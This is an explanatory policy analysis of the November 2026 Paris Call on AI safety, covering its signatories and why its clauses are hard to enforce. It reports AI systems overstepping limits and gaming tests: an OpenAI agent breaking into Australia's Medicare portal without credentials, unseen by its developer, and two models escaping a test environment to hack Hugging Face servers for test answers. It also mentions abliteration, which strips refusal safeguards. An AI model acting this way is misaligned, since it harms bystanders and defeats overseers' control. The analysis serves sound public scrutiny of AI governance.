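# Criticism that the November 2026 Paris Call on AI safety cannot be enforced

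## What is the Paris Call, and who signed it?

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a declaration on the risks of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A group of governments and AI companies signed it on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. The signatories promise to develop common ways of testing these models, to hold developers accountable for safety, and to warn one another when something goes badly wrong. The criticism starts from the fact that the declaration is a non-binding statement of intent, which creates no duty under international law.

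Several other documents have similar names or origins. Macron launched an earlier Paris Call, on security in cyberspace, in 2018. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that dozens of countries, including France, China and India, signed the statement from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) covers another French text, on protecting children from AI, which governments signed on 10 November 2026, a day after the Paris Call.

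### Why governments acted in 2026

During 2026, AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, entered computer systems without permission. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, linked political and industry leaders' growing concern to agents' attempts to break into the systems of businesses and governments, some of which succeeded. The leaders who called for tighter control of AI in September gave the same reason. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they had seen AI systems get past safeguards in tests, exploit security flaws and break into real-world systems.

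European governments also worried about access. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using the newest and most powerful models from Anthropic, an American developer. According to SecurityWeek, Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but he criticised the order as "strictly nationalist". Within days he was discussing with other leaders how "trusted partners" abroad might still use the models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The declaration's opening sentence addresses both concerns, promising AI that is safe and "widely available to all".

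On 14 October Macron devoted a whole meeting of his defence council, where the president and senior ministers settle military and security matters, to AI. But France, the host of the Paris Call, was behind with binding rules of its own. Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* that the security obligations of French companies still depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not debated in full session, almost two years after the European Union's deadline.

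### The earlier initiatives it cites

The signatories present their declaration as a continuation of five earlier efforts:

- The Hiroshima process is work that the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- The Frontier Safety Commitments are promises about managing severe risks that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.
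- The G7 AI meeting in Evian was a working lunch on 17 June 2026, at which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined the G7 leaders to talk about deploying AI safely and fast.
- The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, an episode that Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, presented as unprecedented for the Council.
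- The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" is a statement that national leaders issued two days before that Council meeting.

The last of these matters most for judging the Paris Call, because the signatories of the September call asked for more. They wanted companies to adopt mandatory testing before a model's release, with outside evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN member states to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. By 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed, along with the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. The September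 call was itself non-binding, and no company signed it.

### The meeting at the Élysée

Macron convened the meeting at the Élysée Palace on Monday 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had announced a gathering of practitioners, researchers and industrialists. About 50 people took part, many of them by video. They included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined.

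The French presidency also listed leaders from eight other countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a news-agency report in an Emirati daily, gives that list and also mentions representatives of the United Nations and of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. The list includes no European Union official, although the EU writes the common rules for its 27 members. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, thanked Macron for advancing international cooperation on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

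Macron set out three priorities on X that day: better independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after a serious incident, and more responsibility from developers. He wrote that AI was advancing very quickly and that "this poses real risks to our collective security", as translated in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. He also wrote that he had obtained commitments on these priorities from everyone. This overstated the agreement, because Bessent was on the call and his government did not sign.

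The text follows Macron's priorities closely. On evaluation, policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the findings that are not sensitive. On responsibility, the signatories affirm that everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role, and developers promise, among other things, mechanisms to shut down models within their control. On information sharing, the signatories commit to reporting and early-warning systems for serious incidents, and policy makers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

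### Who signed

Canada and the Netherlands have published different lists of signatories. The earlier list accompanies the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November. The later list appears at the end of the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which went online the next morning.

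| | List of 9 November | List of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Synthesia, Hugging Face, Domyn, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

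Most press coverage used the earlier count. Stanciuc and Nichols both reported six countries and ten companies on 10 November, and Al Bayan named the same six countries. The Dutch list is the better guide to which governments signed, because it is later, it comes from a signatory, and the Canadian page carried a notice that the statement "remains open to new endorsements" and would change. The nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, so an official in The Hague could conceivably have copied a list of participants. But the Dutch page lists all nine under the words "has been signed", and the simpler explanation is that three governments signed late.

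Sakana AI, which is based in Tokyo, dropped off the list just as Japan appeared on it. The Dutch government gave no reason. Sakana may have withdrawn, or a clerk may have left it out by mistake. Until someone explains the change, it is safest to count nine companies as certain signatories and Sakana as doubtful.

The wording of the declaration varies slightly too. In the Dutch copy, and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian copy, which went online about an hour before the French one, leaves out verification, probably because Ottawa published a late draft. The difference has some bearing on enforcement, because verifying a promise means checking that it has been kept.

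The Call's promises about shutdown and outside evaluation apply to "developers of frontier models", so they affect a few of the signatory companies much more than the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models in the world, and Microsoft both develops models and sells access to those of others. Mistral AI is France's leading developer and Cohere is Canada's. Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face work further from the frontier. Synthesia makes video-generation software, Black Forest Labs is best known for image models, and Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models that anyone can download.

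The four civil-society organisations on the Canadian list are supporters, not signatories in the strict sense, because according to its text the declaration is signed by heads of state and government and by chief executives. LawZero is the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. SaferAI assesses how AI companies manage risk, AI Safety Connect brings diplomats and researchers together, and Ifri is a French institute of international relations.

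Of the first six governments to sign, all but France had also signed the September call. If the Dutch list is right, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had also stayed out in September, then signed the Paris Call. The British signature is more striking because the UK had declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 over concerns about national security and "global governance", as the BBC reported. By September 2026, Burnham was saying that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

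### Who stayed out

The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Nichols reported no reason from either government or from Google or Meta, and questioned how effective the commitments could be without the two countries that lead in AI.

American policy offers a partial explanation. In May 2024 the United States, nine other countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of international coordination in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). But in February 2025, the month after the Trump administration took office, Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Bessent's presence in November suggests that Washington had become more willing to discuss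 the risks with other governments, but it was still unwilling to sign a joint text.

China's absence is different because the French presidency did not list it among the participating governments. Google and Meta had at least been in contact with Macron. The head of Google DeepMind attended the lunch in Evian, and Bloomberg reported that Macron planned to meet Meta executives around the same time.

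Many governments that signed the stronger September call, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, have also not signed the Paris Call, and neither has the European Commission. None of them was on the French presidency's list of participants, so they may not have signed only because they were not part of the discussions. They can still sign.

### What kind of document it is

People who argue over whether the Paris Call has force often run together four kinds of instrument.

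A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Companies cannot ordinarily join one. A state that breaks a treaty in force violates international law, and the other parties can demand that it stop and make amends. A law is a rule made by a legislature that binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree, and regulators and courts can punish those who break it. In a non-binding declaration, governments or companies announce what they intend to do. Those that don't follow through risk embarrassment and perhaps the loss of their partners' trust, but not a court case over the declaration itself. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes without a law requiring it. The company can withdraw it without legal penalty, unless another law imposes one.

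The Paris Call is a non-binding declaration for the governments that signed it and a set of voluntary commitments for the companies. The Government of the Netherlands filed it under "Diplomatic statement", and the Élysée under press releases. The text has no clause on ratification or entry into force, no procedure for settling disputes and no penalty. Although the signatories repeatedly use the word "commit", the declaration would be a treaty only if the parties had meant to create legal obligations, and nothing in its form suggests that they did.

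Enforcing a promise requires someone to check whether it has been kept, someone to decide that a signatory has broken it, and a consequence for breaking it. The day after the signing, Nichols wrote that it was not yet clear how these commitments would be enforced. CeSIA, a French AI safety group that is not among the declaration's listed supporters, said the text lacks teeth. Stanciuc, who reported that criticism, noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk.

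## What does the text oblige its signatories to do?

The Paris Call does not legally oblige its signatories to do anything. But non-binding texts differ in how specific their commitments are. If a minister promises a public register of AI incidents by March, journalists can check in April whether it exists, which they cannot do if the minister only recognises the value of transparency. Judging the Paris Call therefore means reading each clause to see who promised what and how anyone could tell that a signatory had fallen short.

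### Three measures of a promise

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out a well-known method in international law and politics for rating agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their behaviour by the rules and procedures of law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given others to apply the rule, interpret it, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules.

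An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding and delegated little, but its wording was moderately precise. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, is vague about what counts as an illegal restraint of trade, but it works because courts decide. Abbott and colleagues call this pairing of loose rules with strong delegation a common and effective response to uncertainty. Much of the Paris Call is also vague, but that would not by itself make it ineffective.

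Delegation covers who checks and who decides whether a signatory has complied, but enforcement also needs consequences for a breach, and none of the three scales measures those. Abbott and colleagues dropped the idea that law requires a sovereign with the power to coerce, since virtually no international institution would pass that test. They also kept compliance out of the definition, so that researchers could ask separately whether more legalized rules are better kept. A low score means that outsiders would find it hard to show that OpenAI or the Dutch government had broken its word, but it does not prove that either will.

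### The clauses, scored

The table below scores the main clauses on the three scales, using the copy that the Government of the Netherlands published. None of these clauses is legally binding, so the obligation column records how firmly the signatories worded each promise. The scores are judgements, and a reader could reasonably score several clauses one step higher or lower.

| Promise | Whose | Obligation, as worded | Precision | Delegation |
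|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a common framework for testing models and managing risk | All | Firm ("committed") | Low | Low: existing networks may help |
| Publish non-sensitive findings and create a shared repository | All | Firm ("agree") | Medium | None |
| Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All | Firm ("commit to ensure") | As precise as the standard | High, where such an authority exists |
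| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Firm ("commit") | Medium | None |
| Support independent evaluation | Developers | Weak ("commit", then heavy qualifiers) | Low | Low: evaluators test, but the developer decides when |
| Build mechanisms for shutting models down | Developers | Firm ("commit") | Medium | None |
| Deal with the removal of safeguards | Developers | None ("acknowledge") | Low | None |
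| Run sound internal governance | Developers | Weak ("recognize", "working on") | Low | Low: an unspecified "independent oversight" |
| Clarify who answers for large-scale damage | Governments | Weak ("recognize the need") | Low | None until legislatures act |
| Share information on serious incidents | All | Firm heading, weak detail ("recognize the value") | Low | None, though signatories may explore a mechanism |
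| Offer confidential channels to whistleblowers | Governments | Firm ("commit") | Medium | Low: whoever runs the channel |

Abbott and colleagues used these scores to sort agreements into eight types. The lowest type, which includes the G7, is weak on all three scales. The Helsinki Final Act ranks one step higher because its wording is more precise. Most of the Paris Call belongs with the G7, but its four promises of medium precision are closer to the Helsinki Final Act.

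The rows differ largely in their verbs. Developers of frontier models "commit" to disclose what their models can do and to build ways of stopping them. They only "acknowledge" the risk that safeguards will be removed and the importance of addressing it. The text's main example is abliteration, a technique for editing a model's internal parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests. It mainly threatens open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that has acknowledged this risk has not promised to do anything about it, so it could release a model whose safeguards can be removed in an afternoon without breaking its word. The drafters probably chose the weaker verb because several signatory companies release or host open-weight models, and the same sentence mentions preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

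The Paris Call uses the word "must" about internal governance, but within a clause that begins with "recognize the importance". That clause says a company's internal governance "must mandate" continuous risk management, real-time monitoring, rigorous red-teaming (attacks by a company's own testers to find a model's faults) and reporting lines that protect researchers. In the next sentence, the developers say they are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure. This is a promise of effort, so a company could still be working on its structure in 2030 without having broken it.

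Governments were just as careful about their own commitments. They commit to whistleblower channels, which a ministry can set up at little cost, but they only recognise a need for clearer liability rules, which would require them to change the law. They want those rules both to protect people harmed by AI and to give AI companies "legal certainty".

The opening commitment, to a common framework for evaluation, is weakened by its conditional wording. The framework "would" rest on common technical standards, and the shared repository "could" include testing protocols and stress-test results. The commitment names specific risks, including the misuse of models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of control over increasingly autonomous models. But the signatories left open what the framework will contain and when it will exist. They also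 agreed to publish only findings that are not sensitive, and each of them will presumably decide what is sensitive in its own work.

Even so, outsiders can check some of these commitments without anyone's permission. In a year's time, a journalist could establish in a morning whether a public repository of test results exists and whether Norway or Canada has a whistleblower channel. A commitment to "reinforcing technical cooperation" is harder to check.

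### What the qualifiers do

The promise on outside testing has more qualifiers than any other. Without them, it would commit developers to support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators. Critics could then point to a clear breach if a signatory refused every outside tester and released a powerful new model.

In the real text, developers support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The company in the example could answer that outside testing was not appropriate for this model, that the risk was too small to justify it, or that its existing arrangements did not provide for it. The signatories named nobody to judge these answers, so the company judges them itself.

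The "existing practices" qualifier weakens the promise more than proportionality does. Under proportionality, the obligation at least grows with the danger, so a developer will find it harder to excuse secrecy about a model that can find holes in banking software than about one that makes training videos. "Existing practices" ties the promise to whatever a company was doing before it signed. A developer that gives outside testers a week before each release can keep doing that, and one that gives them nothing can also claim to be consistent, so on a literal reading the clause cannot require anyone to change. The drafters may only have wanted to protect agreements that companies already have with government testing institutes, for instance on confidentiality, but the text doesn't settle whether that is all they meant.

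Qualifiers of this kind have some justification. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and examining Synthesia's video software for help with bioweapons would waste their time. Giving outsiders deep access to an unreleased model also creates a security risk. National laws often use words like "reasonable" and "proportionate" and are not generally considered unenforceable as a result. But under those laws a regulator or judge eventually decides what was reasonable, as American courts do under the Sherman Act. The Paris Call has no regulator or judge to make that decision.

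The promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks comes before the sentence's qualifiers, which do not seem to apply to it. But it covers only "known" risks, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose. The drafters also did not specify to whom or when developers should disclose, or whether the duty extends to unreleased models that a company uses internally. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on capabilities and risks with their major models, so they would have to change little.

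On shutdown, the developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Including internal use strengthens the commitment, because a promise limited to products would miss the period when a new model is most powerful relative to its safeguards and the fewest outsiders know it exists.

The phrase "within their control" narrows this commitment. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people run copies that the company cannot stop, so the phrase exempts those copies. It also exempts a model that has escaped, although the signatories list loss of control among the risks that worry them most. Nobody can sensibly promise to switch off a model they cannot reach. But the signatories also did not promise to keep their most capable models within reach, which they could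 have done by committing to secure the weights against theft and against escape by the model itself.

The shutdown promise has two smaller weaknesses. The examples in brackets include restrictions and pauses as well as shutdowns, so a developer that can only restrict a model might argue that it has complied. The developers also promise only to have the means of stopping a model, and the text states no condition under which they must use them.

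### The promise of strict compliance

One clause is much stronger than the rest. In it, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised, throughout a model's life. The same authorities are to oversee compliance, and outsiders are to carry out "credible, competent and independent" evaluations. The clause has no "where appropriate" qualifier, and the drafters specified who decides, which they did almost nowhere else. If the whole declaration were written this way, it would be much harder to argue that it cannot be enforced.

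The clause's force depends on whether the standards exist and whether they are already law. If a legislature has already made a safety standard law, companies have to obey it whether or not they signed anything in Paris, so the clause adds little. If no authority has set or recognised a standard, there is nothing to comply with. The clause adds most when an authority has endorsed a standard that is still voluntary, because a signatory company has publicly said it will follow that standard strictly, and refusing would contradict its signature. Governments can easily endorse more standards, because the words "or recognized" let them adopt one that an engineering body or another country has written.

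France shows how wide the gap can be. It hosted the meeting and promised strict compliance with national standards while the delayed cybersecurity law that Loupia described was still unfinished. That law concerns computer security in general, not frontier models specifically.

The drafters also left open which country's authorities count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the United States did not sign. The clause is not limited to the authorities of signatory countries, so on a broad reading these companies have promised to meet the standards of every country where they operate, including standards that those countries have merely recognised. The companies' lawyers would surely prefer a narrower reading, in which each company follows only the standards that already apply to it.

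The promises on outside evaluation raise a similar problem. In this clause all signatories promise it without conditions, but a few lines later the developers promise it only where appropriate. Lawyers usually let a specific provision prevail over a general one, which would favour the developers. A government that wanted the unconditional promise to apply could still cite the clause on strict compliance against them.

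Governments are perhaps more exposed to criticism here than companies. The subject of the sentence is "we", and the verb is "ensure". A company can comply with a standard, but only a government can ensure that others do, and it needs both a standard and an authority to oversee it. An opposition member in Ottawa or The Hague could fairly ask the minister which safety standards for frontier models the country has recognised since 9 November, and which office oversees compliance.

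### What the text leaves out

Several things that would help to enforce a promise are missing altogether:

- There are no risk thresholds, meaning stated levels of capability or danger at which a developer must add safeguards or halt.
- There are no deadlines. The nearest thing to them is a handful of adjectives: "immediate", "timely" and "rapid".
- There is no secretariat to collect incident reports, run the repository or keep a list of whom to call. The signatories mention an existing network of government bodies that test AI, and recognise the role it "can play", but give it no task.
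- There is no review date, so no signatory has to come back and account for what it has done.
- There is no verification procedure. The word "verification" occurs once, in the preamble, and the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada lacks even that.
- There is no consequence for breaking a promise. Signatories cannot suspend or expel one another, and they have not even agreed to name a member that falls short.

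The Paris Call also does not define "frontier models" or "serious" incidents. A company could therefore dispute whether a promise applied to it before anyone considered whether it had kept the promise.

Some of these gaps are easy to explain. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) emphasises that states, companies and activists often prefer softer arrangements. These arrangements have significant advantages and are common where the parties disagree about the rules and guard their independence. It is plausible that nine governments and a group of rival companies could not have agreed on risk thresholds or penalties by 9 November, and that a text containing them would have had fewer signatures.

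Non-binding texts can also lead to binding ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly aspirational and not very precise. The later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned its ideas into binding obligations, with modest institutions to apply them. The Paris signatories similarly describe their aim as laying "the necessary foundations". But governments did not adopt the Covenant until 1966, and frontier AI developers release new models every few months. Governments moved faster on ozone, agreeing a binding but general convention in 1985 and the precise Montreal Protocol two years later.

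Concerns about sovereignty and trade secrets do not explain why the Paris Call has no review date or list of emergency contacts. Governments and companies could agree to meet again in a year, report on progress and keep such a list without giving up either. These omissions are the hardest to excuse because the signatories could have avoided them without making the text any more binding.

### The Medicare break-in, taken through the text

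In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Paris Call came later, so OpenAI could not have broken it. But if the company had already signed, what would the text have required it to do, and by when?

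Australia is on neither published list of signatories, but OpenAI's promises about shutdown and disclosure would have applied wherever the harm occurred. It is less clear whether its promise to share information would have covered Australia, because the text refers to sharing between "companies and government" without specifying which government.

**Before the break-in.** The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places the incident "during internal training and evaluation". Developers promise shutdown mechanisms for that situation, so OpenAI would have needed a way to stop the agent, and it almost certainly had one because the agent was its own. Outside evaluators would have examined the agent beforehand only if OpenAI had thought it appropriate. The clause on strict compliance would have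 added no Australian requirements, because Australia's national AI standards were still being prepared in November.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute and then turned to the Medicare portal, according to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions through the public reports page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

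OpenAI did not detect any of this at the time, and a shutdown mechanism is useless when nobody knows that there is something to shut down. The signatories mention real-time monitoring only in the governance passage, where developers only recognise its importance. That passage refers to monitoring "emergent capabilities", meaning new abilities, not what an agent is doing to other people's computers. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security, who argued that if one of the best-resourced laboratories cannot see its agent probing an outside system in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either, unless they have dedicated monitoring.

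By 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, OpenAI's security team had found the incident by looking back over billions of training and evaluation runs, and had recorded it internally. Nothing in the Paris Call would have required that search. This creates an awkward incentive not to look, since a company that never searches for its own agents' misdeeds has no incident to share and breaks no promise.

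**12 August to 10 September.** OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before it wrote to anyone in Australia. Hashim (2026) argued in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* that this silence was a bigger problem than the hack. It is also where one would most expect the declaration to help. The signatories recognise the value of strengthening reporting arrangements to share "timely information" on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Would this wording have obliged OpenAI to write sooner?

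It could have argued that the incident was not serious. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Coker described the portal's contents as non-sensitive, although Smalley and Greig (2026) wrote in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that it contained private information. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. The Paris signatories want to "align on incident classification", which means they have no common scale yet for settling such an argument.

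Timeliness is easier to judge. Few people would call 29 days timely for reporting a break-in at a government agency, and OpenAI acknowledged that it should have notified the government promptly. But the text sets no deadline, so somebody with authority would have to decide when a delay is too long, and the signatories gave nobody that authority. The verb "recognise" would have protected OpenAI in any case, because a company can recognise the value of better reporting in August and send its email in September without contradicting itself.

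The Call might have been more useful to a worried employee. Its signatory governments commit to giving whistleblowers a safe and confidential way to raise concerns, which is one of the firmest promises in the document. An OpenAI researcher in London who learned of the incident in August could in principle have used a British channel, but a colleague at the San Francisco headquarters could not have relied on an American one because the United States did not sign. Both would also have had to present the break-in as a "systemic" risk, and it is not clear that they could.

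At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the report reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email, according to documents summarised by Information Age.

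So Canberra caused part of the delay, and a stricter duty on OpenAI would not have removed that part. A rapid alert system with a named contact on each side might have. The signatories call such systems "essential", and if they build one, it could be the most useful product of the Paris meeting, but they have not promised to build it by any date. They recognised only the value "of exploring whether" a mechanism for cooperating over incidents would help.

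Under the Paris Call, Australia would have had nobody to complain to afterwards, and OpenAI would not have had to investigate or report to anyone. The policy makers recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible when harm "crosses borders", as it did in this case, but that recognition provides no remedy. On 10 November, the day after the signing in Paris, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that fail to notify it of cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", Information Age reported. "Rapidly" is no more precise than "timely", but the regulator could decide that 29 days was too long and penalise the company.

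## Why does the French safety group CeSIA call the declaration too weak?

CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) is an independent non-profit in Paris, led by executive director Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. It does research and training on the major risks of AI and advises on policy. The day after the signing, Stanciuc reported that CeSIA says the Paris Call "lacks teeth". Under the headline, she added that the companies promise shutdown switches and outside testing, "but there are no shared risk limits". A shared limit would apply to every developer. For example, governments could agree that nobody may release a model above a certain level of hacking skill.

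The declaration contains no such limits, as anyone who reads it can confirm. Whether it is too weak depends on what would count as strong enough, and CeSIA had spent more than a year explaining its view on that in a campaign and a series of newsletters. These all predate the declaration, so they show the reasoning behind the group's objection but not what it thinks of particular clauses.

The closest parallel is CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter about the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. Delegations from more than 80 countries attended, and they organised their final statement around seven "chakras". CeSIA counted the word "voluntary" 15 times in the statement and described voluntary principles as "all but designed to be sidestepped or ignored". The Paris signatories never use "voluntary", and they use "commit" and related words about a dozen times. But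 a commitment without legal force is still voluntary, so the criticism of New Delhi applies to Paris too.

CeSIA has ties to the people it criticised. It ran a consultation with the organisers of the Paris Peace Forum, and Macron held his meeting on the forum's opening day. The two organisations sent a questionnaire to public-interest researchers in the spring for their *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026). CeSIA had also criticised Macron before, complaining in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* that his February 2025 summit had brought no significant progress on international coordination over risks.

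### What CeSIA wants instead

In September 2025, the non-profits CeSIA and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid. The Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the campaign at a high-level UN meeting in New York. CeSIA (2025) argued in its press release that countries acting separately cannot manage a technology that crosses borders. The organisers urged governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

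More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the call, according to the campaign's page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and several leading Chinese figures, among them Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic, also signed, so both had asked for much more than their employers later promised by signing the Paris Call.

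The campaigners want three layers of enforcement. A treaty would set the same rules everywhere, so that developers could not escape them by moving. National regulators would license advanced AI systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would write common auditing methods and check for itself that companies and countries comply.

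They hoped for one of two intermediate steps by the end of 2026. Either the UN General Assembly would start on a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing countries would launch talks on a binding treaty. The Paris Call looks a little like the second step, since a group of willing governments issued it seven weeks before the deadline, but the governments named no red lines and launched no talks.

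CeSIA's demands are fairly mainstream. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed the idea of an IAEA for AI in 2023. CeSIA quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying in February 2026 that "the world may need something like an IAEA", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that a global treaty with enforcement, signed by China, was possible. Both men joined the Paris meeting. In the September call, seven weeks before that meeting, five of the governments that signed the Paris declaration urged UN members to explore a similar idea, but the declaration does not include it.

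There also seems to be public demand for binding rules. CeSIA analysed 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and found that 73% mentioned safety and that more supported binding instruments than voluntary ones, even among companies. People who write to the UN about AI governance are more likely than most to favour it, so these figures are weak evidence of wider public opinion. This is less of a problem for the French poll behind the newsletter on the 2025 summit, which found that large majorities across the political spectrum supported international red lines and compulsory independent audits.

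### Does competition reward carelessness?

The case for limits and inspectors is roughly that competing developers each gain by spending less time on safety. If they promise to be careful without agreeing on a limit, each decides for itself whether it has been careful enough. Governments therefore need to set common limits and appoint inspectors to check that developers comply.

The Paris Call barely changes companies' incentive to skip outside testing, because its promise on outside evaluation has so many qualifiers. Suppose two companies each have a new model ready, and proper outside testing would delay a release by two months. If both test, neither gains an advantage, but if only one does, the other has the market to itself for two months. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever it expects its rival to do, although both might prefer that everybody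 tested.

CeSIA's best-known example dates from the spring of 2026. Anthropic reportedly found in testing that its model Claude Mythos Preview could identify thousands of unknown security holes in common operating systems and browsers. The company judged the model too dangerous to release to the public and gave access to only about twenty businesses. In its May newsletter, *Téléphone rouge*, CeSIA recalled that it had welcomed this caution but warned that competitors would soon release similar models. Barely two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which experts rated as equally capable.

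This does not quite fit the prisoner's dilemma, because Anthropic held its model back despite the competition. Competition made that caution much less useful, since the public could soon get similar abilities elsewhere. The release of GPT-5.5 also does not prove that OpenAI skimped on safety, since OpenAI may have tested the model thoroughly and considered its safeguards good enough. If CeSIA is right to blame competitive pressure, a better example is Anthropic's decision in early 2026 to drop a pledge never to train or deploy a new model without sufficient safety measures.

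The best reply to CeSIA is that developers have selfish reasons to be safe, because accidents lead to lawsuits and drive away customers. CeSIA itself made a similar argument in its July newsletter *Attachez vos ceintures*, saying that aviation developed because of safety standards, not in spite of them. If safety helps airlines attract passengers, it might also help AI developers attract customers.

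But a plane's passengers are the airline's customers, whereas an AI agent can harm people who have never dealt with its developer. The same newsletter reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a bystander, to steal the answers to the test. (Both companies signed the Paris Call in November.) Market pressure gives bystanders much less protection than the limited amount it gives customers, so CeSIA's argument is strongest for the harms that worry governments most, such as attacks on public systems.

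### Who decides what is safe enough?

The Mythos episode is better evidence for the need for a common limit than for the claim that companies cut corners. Two developers had models of similar ability, but one considered its model too dangerous to release and the other released its own. If both had promised to be responsible without agreeing on a shared limit, both could have said they kept their promise.

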